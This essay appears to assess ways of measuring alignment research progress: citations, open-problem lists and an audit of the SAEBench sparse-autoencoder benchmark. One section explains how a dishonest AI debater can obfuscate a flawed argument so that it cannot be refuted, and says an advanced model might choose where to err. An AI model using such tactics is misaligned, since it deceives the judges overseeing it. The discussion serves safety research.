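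People who don't work on alignment also cite alignment papers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined the field's assumptions through four influential papers, chosen partly because each had more than 1,000 citations. All four concern learning from human feedback or training AI assistants, using methods that also make chatbots more useful to customers. Even if all 519 safety papers accepted by the three conferences from 2022 to 2024 had cited OpenAI's instruction-following paper, they would account for only about 4% of its 13,000 citations. Safety papers published elsewhere account for some of the rest, but a great many probably come from people who wanted a better model. Someone who fears that more useful models bring danger closer might count those citations against the paper.

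A paper may also cite work to criticize it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 5.5% of the ethics papers that refer to AI safety as trying to discredit the other side, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers that refer to ethics. Outright attacks are therefore fairly rare, at least between these two fields. Routine citations are a more common problem. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces SAEs as a "specific and promising approach", but a paper that tried them and found them useless would cite the same early work and add just as much to its citation count.

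Normalised scores are also delayed. Dimensions, a database that competes with OpenAlex, gives them only to papers that are at least two years old (*What is the FCR?*). OpenAlex uses a window of four calendar years, so a paper from 2023 has a complete score only at the end of 2026. The same window captures more of a paper's lifetime citations in some fields than in others. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that 62.2% of the citations in papers on reward modelling, the part of training that learns from human ratings, went to work less than two years old, compared with 46.8% in papers on the related subject of evaluation metrics.

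Citations lag behind changes in opinion, so it is hard to tell from them whether researchers have lost confidence in a method. The SAE preprint appeared on 15 September 2023, so its four-year window runs to the end of 2026, and the criticism of SAEs in 2025 falls in the third year. A single score would combine citations from before and after the criticism. Yearly counts would separate them but would still be hard to interpret. Some papers that appeared in late 2025 were written before their authors had seen the criticism, and papers reporting that SAEs had failed at something would also cite the original. A researcher who still believed in SAEs might by then cite a newer design instead. Citations could therefore rise or fall without confidence doing the same. To trace the effect, someone would have to merge the preprint and conference records, sort the citing papers by date, and read enough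 of them to see which ones used the method.

The early citations should be read with the same care. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to the charisma of Neel Nanda, who later presented DeepMind's pragmatic turn, and to the many enthusiastic young researchers he was mentoring. If agarriga is right, part of the rise in citations came from Nanda's influence over what newcomers chose to study.

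### Citations as evidence of use

Citations are most convincing as evidence that other people found a use for a piece of work. Praise from its authors or a panel doesn't show that anyone built on it. Citations easily show such use for the four papers on human feedback and assistants. Groups with different aims can agree on this, because even a researcher who expects the method to fail on more capable systems can still accept that a great many people have used it.

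Researchers can use a result without checking it, though. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found no independent verification in any of the ten papers in its pilot.

Citations are stronger evidence when they come from outside the group that produced the work, since loyalty and shared assumptions explain fewer of them. *Whose fairness?* counted citations from within its own 692 papers separately from citations in the wider literature. The two counts ranked the topics in almost the same order, so insiders and outsiders in that case mostly favoured the same topics. The same comparison would be worth making for each alignment agenda.

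Someone would still need to read some of the citing papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified 59 papers that try to connect safety and ethics constructively and 32 that attack the other side. Reward modelling comes up in 15 of the constructive papers and 12 of the hostile ones. Some of the constructive papers use it to work on whose values an AI system should have, while some of the hostile ones object that contested values can't be combined into a single target. A citation count would add these papers together, but one person could read all 27.

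## Solved items on published lists of open problems

Counting solved problems from a published list seems to measure progress more directly than counting citations, since a paper can collect thousands of citations without solving anything. The list's authors say in advance what they want solved, and anyone can count the solutions a few years later.

Alignment researchers have written many lists of open problems, mostly to attract people to the problems. Any tracking of solved items came later. *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* introduced a tracker for one of the longest lists so that people could find problems that interested them and avoid duplicating each other's work. Using a list to measure progress requires further decisions, which the researchers who wrote it may never have made.

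### From a list to a score

Someone has to write the items, decide how big each one is, give each a weight, and decide what counts as a solution. The score is then

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where n is the number of items, w is an item's weight, and s is 1 for a solved item, 0 for an unsolved one, and something in between for a partial solution.

The simplest scheme gives every item a weight of 1, but then the score depends on how finely the list is divided. Suppose a list has ten items and researchers have solved two, so the score is 20%. If the author had split one of the solved items into five, the list would have 14 items, six of them solved, and the score would be 43%. Splitting an unsolved item instead would give 2 out of 14, or 14%, even though the research is the same. Giving each of the five parts a weight of one fifth keeps the score at 20%, but this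 assumes that the parts are equally important. Researchers who solve the four easy parts of a hard item get 0.8 of a point, even if nearly all the difficulty was in the fifth.

Scoring partial solutions also requires judgement. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper reported on two puzzles. For each, he had trained a small network to label inputs according to a hidden rule, and he asked people to recover the rule as pseudocode. Researchers solved the first. They didn't find the rule for the second, but they explained how the network worked, and Casper counted this as a solution "with some reservations". The share of puzzles solved is 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on whether the second explanation is given no credit, half credit or full credit. Someone whose goal is to understand models might even prefer that explanation to the pseudocode Casper asked for.

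### The lists and their record

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five problems, including avoiding reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, and distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those in its training. These are whole research areas, so a problem like distributional shift is unlikely to be declared solved. Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) lists much smaller questions, many of them suitable for beginners. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) includes both broad research areas and smaller questions. The most recent list in the table below comes from the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

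| List | Date | Items | Form of an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | June 2016 | 5 | A research area, such as "safe exploration" |
| Nanda | December 2022 | 200, according to the title | A question or suggestion, with a difficulty grade from A to D |
| *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* | April 2024 | 18 challenges, over 200 questions | A broad challenge or a research question |
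| UK AISI | May 2025 | 14 | An experiment to run or a notion to formalise |

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, has a looser form. It reviews problems that the field "may benefit from prioritizing".

Readers may be unsure when an item in any of these forms has been solved. UK AISI's team concedes that many of its problems are "not concrete enough to work on yet", and one of its 14 items consists of several questions about a single debate protocol. Nanda's list includes an invitation to explore random neurons, which can't be finished, and a suggestion to pick an open problem from the end of another paper.

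Nanda's list seems to be the only one of these with a public tally. Volunteers record work on it in a spreadsheet and an online table. In July 2023, someone used these records to set up a bet on a forecasting site, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). Twelve problems had existing work then. At the start of 2025, the same person counted 29, an increase of roughly one a month, and settled the bet at 14% by dividing 29 by 200.

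The number 200 comes from the list's title. The online table, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (also the title of a review by Sharkey and colleagues), has 339 numbered rows, and 29 out of 339 is 8.6%. Some of the extra rows come from splitting one problem into several. For example, four consecutive rows cover how models with three or four layers differ from those with two, and only the suggested place to look changes from row to row.

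This tally also counted an item as "solved" if someone had put something in a column headed "Existing Work", which is a weak standard. In the other tracker, *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, one contributor wrote "I believe this project presents a partial solution", and another linked a paper that "may tackle" the problem. The same web page on how transformers add numbers appears under two items, one on two-digit addition and one on five-digit addition and subtraction. The tally may be too low in other places, because it misses work that nobody entered.

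### Obfuscated arguments in debate

Even an expert who reads the work closely may struggle to say whether it solves an item. One example comes from debate between AI systems, a training method that rewards the winner. Its supporters hope honesty will be the winning strategy. In the recursive version, debater A breaks a hard question into smaller ones and answers each. Debater B disputes one of the answers, A breaks that one down further, and they continue until the judge can check what remains.

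*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest A can cheat by choosing the smaller questions so that only one of the answers is wrong and neither debater can feasibly work out which. The paper mentions testing whether a number is prime as an example. Suppose A claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A supports this with 1,000 smaller claims, each stating that the number has no divisor in some range, and together the ranges reach up to its square root. B can quickly show that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal a divisor, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. B therefore knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it.

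In this case B could just show the judge the test, but many questions have no such shortcut. The judge also can't let B win just for claiming that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest B could say that about a sound argument. In UK AISI's general statement of the problem, a dishonest debater can construct a flawed argument like this in polynomial time, which remains manageable as questions get bigger, but an honest one may need exponential time to refute it, which soon becomes impractical.

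Prover-estimator debate makes B's job easier. A, the prover, still breaks the question down, but B, the estimator, only has to say how likely each answer is to be right. In the example, B can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. Together these estimates imply one expected error, so they do not support A's conclusion that the number is prime. They are also hard for A to attack, because B's estimate is badly wrong only for the false claim, and A can't tell that claim apart from the others. Computer scientists call this computational indistinguishability. The full protocol has to handle less tidy cases, and it gives out rewards in every round.

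UK AISI described the protocol shortly before the proof came out and named two assumptions behind it. The first is stability, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates do not change the final answer much. UK AISI expects most real computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater might misstate the question at the start, which would ruin everything that follows. The second assumption is that an honest prover can estimate probabilities accurately enough to know which claim to pursue next.

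Someone who only wanted a protocol that resists obfuscation under clearly stated assumptions could reasonably call the problem solved. The paper uses the word "mitigate", which seems about right. UK AISI's team wrote its list with the protocol in mind and still asks whether obfuscated arguments occur in real AI debates, and whether debate works at all with human participants or current AI systems. A researcher who cares mostly about experiments would want those questions answered before giving much credit.

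Even a complete solution would not resolve concerns about deliberate deception. UK AISI says that learning theory would then usually guarantee correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases. A sufficiently advanced model might be able to choose those cases, and even a 0.1% error rate is not very reassuring if the errors fall on the most important questions. One commenter on the agenda did not expect debate to work but thought the team's subproblems would be useful anyway. Someone with that view might accept the proof and still give the item a low weight.

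The protocol also created new items. At least four of UK AISI's 14 problems concern its assumptions:

- whether the prover can get by with less accurate estimates;
- whether theorems can turn unstable arguments into stable ones;
- whether avoiding deliberate mistakes requires less stability than avoiding all mistakes;
- whether instability is a problem in practice.

If researchers solve a third item on a list of ten and add four questions that the solution raised, the score goes from 2 out of 10 to 3 out of 14, or from 20% to 21%. A more fruitful solution that added six questions would lower the score to 19%.

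### A list that a computer can mark

Mathematicians can avoid some of these arguments. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Each problem is a statement in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and a system solves it by proving either the statement or its negation. A separate program checks each proof, so no panel has to decide whether it is good enough. The program accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the original statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes a fresh check of every step.

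The list still produces several different scores. In the main run, five models had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a third problem in that run, but this solution didn't count because it cost $405. It had exceeded the limit because Astra's real prices were about twice what the software assumed. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to 5, or 7%. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main run.

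By 29 October 2026, the total had reached 17, or 25%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a results page that counts solutions by anyone. Many of these solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Unlike the 3%, which measures what one model could do at a fixed price, the 25% measures how much of the list is finished. Someone who wants to know how far a field has advanced needs the 25%, but it gives little information about what the advance cost or who made it.

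Here too, the score depends on how problems are divided into items. The 68 statements cover 65 problems. One problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate item, so a proof that the answer is 6 would settle all three. That proof would score 4.4%, more than Astra scored in the main run. In an earlier project, an AI agent resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The nine belonged to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved.

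A computer also can't check whether a problem was open in the first place. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, reports that the model had found solutions in existing papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main database of these problems and later co-wrote the benchmark paper. In the database, "open" meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. Alignment researchers publish across conferences, preprints and forums, so the same mistake would be easy to make in their field.

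Researchers could formalize some alignment problems in Lean. UK AISI's team points to conjectures from the Alignment Research Center, a theory group, that a proof could in principle settle. But formal proofs can be very laborious. After an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a known result missing from Lean's library.

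Most of UK AISI's theoretical problems are a poor fit for a different reason. One asks for a formal definition of honesty that could replace correctness as the target of debate. Lean can check a proof once people have agreed on the statement, but here the task is to find the right statement. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge a similar limit in mathematics, where their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems but not the ability to find them.

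It is also hard to decide whether a negative answer counts as progress. Disproving an Erdős conjecture earns the same credit as proving it. But UK AISI wants an algorithm for "unexploitable search", which would prevent a model from choosing whichever of many acceptable answers serves a hidden purpose. If someone proved that no such algorithm could exist, a theorist might call the item solved, but a developer who needed the algorithm would have to do without it.

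### Disagreement over what belongs on the list

A list of open problems reflects the priorities of whoever writes it. Bloom calls his selection of 68 Erdős problems from 652 open ones "very personal and subjective", and seven of the 68 concern a single topic that he and Erdős both liked. All 14 of UK AISI's problems came from its work on debate. The commenter who doubted debate pointed out that one could equally start by asking what would make learning from human feedback work, which would presumably produce a different list.

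Funders influence the score as well as the list. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million, says it deliberately chose areas it thinks the field underrates. If its grants succeed, solutions will accumulate in those areas, and a score based on the fund's own list will rise faster than one based on almost any other list. The fund's *Our priority research areas* covers both preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they may attempt and designing systems that do not attempt them. Someone who thinks only the second would help in the long run would have to score the two separately.

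Easy items also tend to be solved first. Among the first 98 items in the spreadsheet for Nanda's list, contributors had linked work for 8 of the 13 items with grade A, the easiest, but for only 11 of the other 85. Overall, 19% of these items have linked work. Giving each harder item five times the weight of a grade A item would lower this to 14%. Similarly, many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. A quick early rise in the score may therefore be a poor guide to how soon the remaining items will be solved. People who care only about the hard items may not see that rise as progress at all.

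Researchers abandon some problems without solving them. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own project ideas when Nanda's list was more than a year and a half old, partly because many of Nanda's ideas no longer reflected what some researchers considered the frontier. Nanda's team at DeepMind has since become more sceptical of work on toy models, which is the subject of a good part of the list. Abandoned problems that stay on the list keep the score low even if they aren't difficult. Removing 100 unsolved rows from the table of 339 would raise the score from 8.6% to 12.1% without any new research.

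Researchers can also change what a problem means. UK AISI wants debate protocols that can withstand systematic human error, and the same commenter objected that in a detailed enough model, all human error is systematic, so the item could expand to cover the whole alignment problem. A reply on behalf of the team proposed a narrower version, which assumes that people are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions and requires a protocol that reports uncertainty if errors on that fraction could change the answer. The narrower version is a better research problem because someone might solve it. But if someone did, "systematic human error" would be marked as solved even though most of the commenter's concern would remain.

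Lists can also only include problems that someone has thought of. This is a serious limitation if the alignment researcher Richard Ngo is right that major advances solve problems nobody could specify beforehand.

People who publish lists of open problems at least state their priorities. UK AISI's team explains that its problems come from a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The sketch has four main claims: training has taught the systems to play the debate game well, the game rewards correct answers, the systems will behave similarly once in use, and being correct most of the time is safe enough. A reader who doubts one of these claims can give less weight to the problems that depend on it. Readers can't adjust citation counts this way, because thousands of authors chose what to cite for reasons they mostly did not record.

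This defence only partly works, because a reader can change the weights but can't add the missing items. Someone who gives debate no weight would get no score from UK AISI's list. Readers would also need a record of solved items, which most of these lists lack.

Still, a fixed list makes it harder to report only successes. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announcements of AI solutions in mathematics give "a numerator without a denominator", since nobody knows how many problems the systems failed to solve. Alignment researchers who announce their best results create the same problem. The volunteers' records for Nanda's list are crude, but at the start of 2025 they at least showed that about 310 of the 339 rows had no finished work.

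## How SAEBench ranks sparse autoencoders and how reliable the ranking is

A benchmark avoids the argument over whether someone has solved a listed problem, because a program scores every entry the same way. SAEBench is a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its users mostly want the same thing, a better SAE, so most doubts about its scores are about measurement rather than values. In May 2026, one of SAEBench's co-authors published an audit in which several of the benchmark's metrics did badly.

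### What an SAE does

In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that SAE researchers often use, the activations that an SAE rewrites are a list of 2,304 numbers. SAE researchers generally assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and that the model fits in more concepts than it has numbers by letting the directions overlap slightly. An SAE tries to recover the directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give its basic form as two equations:

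h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The encoder, on the top line, multiplies the activations x by a matrix of learned weights W_E, adds a learned constant b_E, and replaces every negative result with zero. The output h has one number for each of the SAE's latents, which are its candidate features. An SAE may have 65,000 latents, of which perhaps 50 or 100 are active (above zero) on any one piece of text. The decoder, on the bottom line, rebuilds the activations. Each column of W_D is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its strength in h, then sums the results and adds a constant b_D.

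Developers train the network to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is λ times the sum of the latents' strengths, which penalizes using many latents at once. Developers choose λ, and a larger value gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. Several newer designs drop this penalty and keep only the strongest latents.

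This formula doesn't depend on whether a latent means anything to a person. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the latents against, so developers have mostly relied on reconstruction with a given number of active latents, the measure that DeepMind's team came to doubt. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time. Such an SAE would be like a dictionary with an entry for every sentence instead of every word, and nobody would learn much from it.

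The pressure to use few latents can also distort them. The benchmark's web page, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), describes a hypothetical SAE with one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But the SAE can activate one latent instead of two by including "starts with S" in the latent for "short", which leaves an arbitrary gap in the general latent. Researchers call this feature absorption. It improves an SAE's score on the traditional measure, because the SAE needs fewer active latents for the same reconstruction.

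### Eight metrics and over 200 SAEs

SAEBench therefore measures several properties that people who use SAEs might care about.

| Metric | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Swaps the model's activations for the SAE's reconstruction and checks how much worse the model predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe what activates a latent, then checks whether a judge can use the description to predict which texts activate it |
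| Sparse probing | Trains a classifier for a known concept, such as whether a text is in French, on only a few latents |
| Feature absorption | Looks for words on which the latent for a first letter fails because other latents have taken over |
| RAVEL | Edits latents to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that related facts stay the same |
| Unlearning | Suppresses latents linked to dangerous biology and checks that the model loses that knowledge but little else |
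| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Switches off latents linked to a misleading cue and checks whether a biased classifier improves |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switches off latents linked to one category and checks that only that category's classifier suffers |

SCR and TPP were new, and they are the two metrics that the audit criticises most. For SCR, the program trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The program then switches off the N latents most closely linked to gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

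SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before)

A_before and A_after are the classifier's accuracy before and after the change, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If accuracy rises from 60% to 69% and the classifier trained without the bias reaches 90%, the score is 9/30, or 0.3.

For TPP, the program trains a classifier for each of several professions and switches off the N latents most closely linked to one profession, such as accountant. It then takes the accuracy lost by the accountant classifier and subtracts the average accuracy lost by the others. If the accountant classifier loses ten percentage points and the others lose an average of two, the result for accountants is 0.08. The program repeats this for each profession, and the TPP score is the mean of the results. An SAE does well on both metrics if it keeps each concept in a few latents that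 contain little else.

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs for comparison, all on the same data in the same order. The SAEs cover seven designs, three widths (roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents), six levels of sparsity and two language models.

The Matryoshka SAE gave very different results from the other designs. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct the activations using all its latents. A Matryoshka SAE also has to reconstruct them using only the first portion of its latents, then a larger portion, and so on, like a set of nesting dolls. This encourages it to put general concepts in the early latents and details in the later ones. With fewer than 100 active latents, it came fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered. But it came first on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and at or near the top on sparse probing, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction would have had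 little reason to pursue it. Its advantage also grew with size, as most designs did worse on SCR when they were wider, while Matryoshka SAEs generally did better.

The advantage often disappeared above 200 active latents, and on Pythia-160M, the smaller of the two language models, Matryoshka SAEs had no such lead on SCR. Better training had already reversed an earlier finding. The basic design shown in the equations above had low absorption in the first version of the results, but the highest of all after the team improved its training method. The team thinks the original SAEs had looked good because many of their latents never became active.

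Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight metrics into one score, because users want different things from an SAE, the metrics differ in scale and noise, and any set of weights would be arbitrary. The two groups in the invented ratings example had the same problem with the weight w. A researcher who wants to edit a model's behaviour may care most about RAVEL, while one who wants to read the SAE's latents may prefer automated interpretability. SAEBench can therefore rank SAEs on each metric but not overall.

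### Five requirements and three tests

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that some of their metrics were noisy, but thought that SCR and absorption showed clear differences between designs, with Matryoshka SAEs leading by 30–40%. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) is much less confident in SCR. He left unlearning out of his audit. He also left out SAEBench's absorption metric, which he helped build, because he regards it as a test for one specific fault.

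He did include sae-probes, a version of sparse probing added to the benchmark after the paper came out. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and a more careful method for choosing the classifier's settings. Its tasks come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which reported that classifiers built on SAEs did worse than ordinary ones.

Chanin begins with what a good metric should do, even if nobody knows a model's true features:

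- its score should rise with the SAE's true quality in settings where that quality is known;
- its score should rise as the SAE trains;
- it should give nearly the same score each time someone runs it on the same SAE;
- it should separate different SAEs by much more than its own fluctuations;
- it should rank SAEs in the same order when someone changes a setting that is not supposed to matter.

He could not check all five with a single collection of SAEs, so he ran three tests. He scored the same SAE repeatedly, new SAEs at many points during training, and SAEs trained on artificial data whose features he knew.

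### The smallest reliable difference

For the repeated scoring, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on a published SAE with 65,000 latents, using a different random seed each time. The seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, such as which examples it samples. The SAE never changed, so any difference between an evaluation's five scores was noise.

A researcher can turn those differences into a rule for comparing two SAEs. Suppose the researcher scores SAEs A and B once each. Each score is the SAE's true score plus an error with standard deviation σ. The variances of independent errors add, so the difference between the two scores has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of σ√2. If A and B are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution, the difference will be within 1.96 standard deviations of zero 95% of the time. A researcher who knew σ could therefore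 ignore any gap smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ.

But Chanin had only an estimate of σ, the standard deviation s of five scores, and five scores can easily give too low a figure. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with a value from Student's t distribution, which for five scores (four degrees of freedom) is 2.776:

smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The results vary widely between metrics. In the table, k is the number of latents a classifier may use and N is the number of latents switched off.

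| Metric | Mean score | s | Smallest reliable difference | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.6% |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 1% |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 2% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 5% |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 18% |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 88% |

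An SAE has to score above 0.808 on sae-probes to be reliably better than one that scores 0.800. On TPP with 50 latents switched off, it has to score above 0.177 to be reliably better than one that scores 0.094, which is almost twice as much. With N = 10, the setting Chanin treats as standard, the mean TPP score is only 0.025 and s is 0.010. The smallest reliable difference is about 0.039, which is larger than the mean score.

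RAVEL's combined score is so steady partly because the errors in its two component scores cancel. It averages a score for changing the target fact and a score for leaving other facts alone, which have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. Runs that change the target fact more also seem to disturb the other facts more.

Averaging S runs of each SAE changes the multiplier from 3.93 to t × √(2/S), where t now has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. The multiplier falls to about 2.3 with three runs each and 1.5 with five. (Chanin's appendix gives 1.6 and 1.0, which are lower than his formula implies.) Five runs each would reduce the TPP figure from 0.083 to about 0.031, which is still a third of the mean score.

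These thresholds are rules of thumb, because s varied by up to a factor of two across the four SAEs on which Chanin measured it. They also apply to only one comparison at a time. Seven equally good designs make 21 pairs, so with a 5% error rate, about one pair would appear to differ by chance.

The problem gets worse when someone tries many ideas and keeps the best. Karvonen wrote in a comment on *SAEBench* (Can, Karvonen and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark's announcement on LessWrong, that training six SAEs costs about $1 and that improving SAEs might be a good early target for automated AI research. Suppose an automated researcher trains 100 equally good variants and scores each once on TPP with N = 50. On average, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 0.147 instead of 0.094. Because the variants are equally good, this apparent 56% improvement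 is all noise. The same search on sae-probes would produce a false gain of less than 1%.

Noise of this kind can't easily explain the 30–40% lead of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues mostly reported SCR with N = 20, for which the smallest reliable difference is about 13% of the mean score. SCR could still be reliably measuring the wrong thing.

### Scores during training

In the next test, Chanin trained four very different SAEs, two of them Matryoshka SAEs, and scored each one 28 times during training. Sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score all rose. TPP fell for all four SAEs when N was 50 or more, and SCR fell for the two ordinary SAEs even with N = 10. A developer monitoring those two with SCR would have concluded that training was making them worse.

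A falling score may still reflect a real change in the SAE. SCR and TPP switch off a fixed number of latents, such as ten, and these will cover less of a concept if the SAE divides it into finer pieces as it trains. Karvonen and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why wider SAEs tend to do worse on SCR. If this is right, SCR measures how concentrated a concept is in a few latents, which may matter to some users but is a poor guide to an SAE's overall quality.

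Chanin's summary of these results is also too broad. He writes that TPP gets worse the more an SAE trains, but with N = 10 it improved for all four. Some of the worst results come from N = 500, and Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their comparisons between designs were unreliable at that value.

Most SAE research compares much smaller changes. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested sizes sampled at each training step. He trained each variant three times with different random seeds, because training runs of the same variant produce slightly different SAEs, and scoring one SAE repeatedly doesn't measure that variation.

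Chanin then divided the variation in each metric's scores into three parts: differences between variants, differences between training runs of the same variant, and fluctuations within a run. Differences between variants made up more than 20% of the total in fewer than one in a thousand simulations of pure noise. Only 7 of the 34 metrics exceeded 20%, counting each value of k or N as a separate metric. Four were basic measures that SAEBench reports alongside reconstruction, two were versions of sae-probes (k = 1 and k = 5), and one was RAVEL's combined score. Another twelve fell between 10% and 20%, which he regards as weak evidence.

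Even seven may be slightly too high, because the simulations treated every score as independent, and scores from the same training run tend to resemble each other. A standard analysis of variance can allow for this by comparing the differences between variants with the differences between training runs. The resulting ratio must exceed 4.1 to be significant at the 5% level. In Chanin's figures, sae-probes has ratios of about 10 and 8, but RAVEL's is only about 2.9.

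The metrics that are most consistent across seeds also differ on which variant is best. One variant ranked first on all four basic measures with all three seeds, while a different one ranked first on sae-probes with k = 5, also with all three seeds. A developer who trusts both the basic measures and sae-probes still has to decide which matters more.

Chanin also checked how closely the metrics' rankings agree. For the four very different SAEs, the average rank correlation between two metrics was 0.44. For the four similar ones it was 0.08, which is close to no agreement. Even within sparse probing, the rankings for k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4.

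Each of these rankings contains only four SAEs, so individual correlations are very rough. Swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8. The variants may also be almost equally good, in which case even excellent metrics would rank them in unrelated orders. The drop from 0.44 to 0.08 is good evidence that developers can't use the suite as a whole to choose between similar variants, but it doesn't show which metrics are unreliable.

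### SAEs with known features

A reliable metric can still be invalid, and checking its validity requires a known correct answer. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides one by replacing the language model with artificial data.

They begin with 16,384 features, each a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. To make one artificial activation, a program decides which features are active, gives each of them a strength, and adds them up:

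a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄ + b

Here d is a feature's direction, c is its strength (zero if the feature is inactive), and b is a constant. On average, 34 features are active at once. To make the data more realistic, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make some features far more common than others and make some tend to occur together. They arrange 10,880 of the features in trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, just as a golden retriever must also be a dog. Two children of the same parent are never active together.

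The SAE receives only the finished activations, but the researchers know every feature used to make them. They pair each latent with a different feature, making the pairs as similar as possible, and average the similarity between the paired directions. This average, called the mean correlation coefficient, is 1 if the SAE has found the directions exactly. A separate F1 score measures whether each latent is active at the right times.

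Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores despite reconstructing the data poorly. A design called Matching Pursuit reconstructed the data best but recovered the features badly. These results, which don't use SCR or TPP, support SAEBench's case against relying on reconstruction. They support Matryoshka SAEs less strongly, because the artificial data contain the kind of hierarchy that the design is meant to handle.

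For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs and seven sparsity levels, and built artificial versions of three metrics. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and how well the SAEs recovered the true directions.

| Metric | With few latents | With many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 (k = 1) | 0.49 (k = 16) |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 (k = 1) | 0.87 (k = 16) |
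| TPP | −0.03 (N = 10) | 0.60 (N = 500) |
| SCR | 0.65 (N = 10) | −0.64 (N = 500) |

Sparse probing does reasonably well throughout but is poor at distinguishing good SAEs from very good ones. With k = 16, almost every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP does not predict recovery when N = 10. Chanin also tested it on features too rare for these SAEs to track, where its scores shouldn't correlate with the SAEs' quality. The correlation was 0.42, higher than for the features the SAEs did track.

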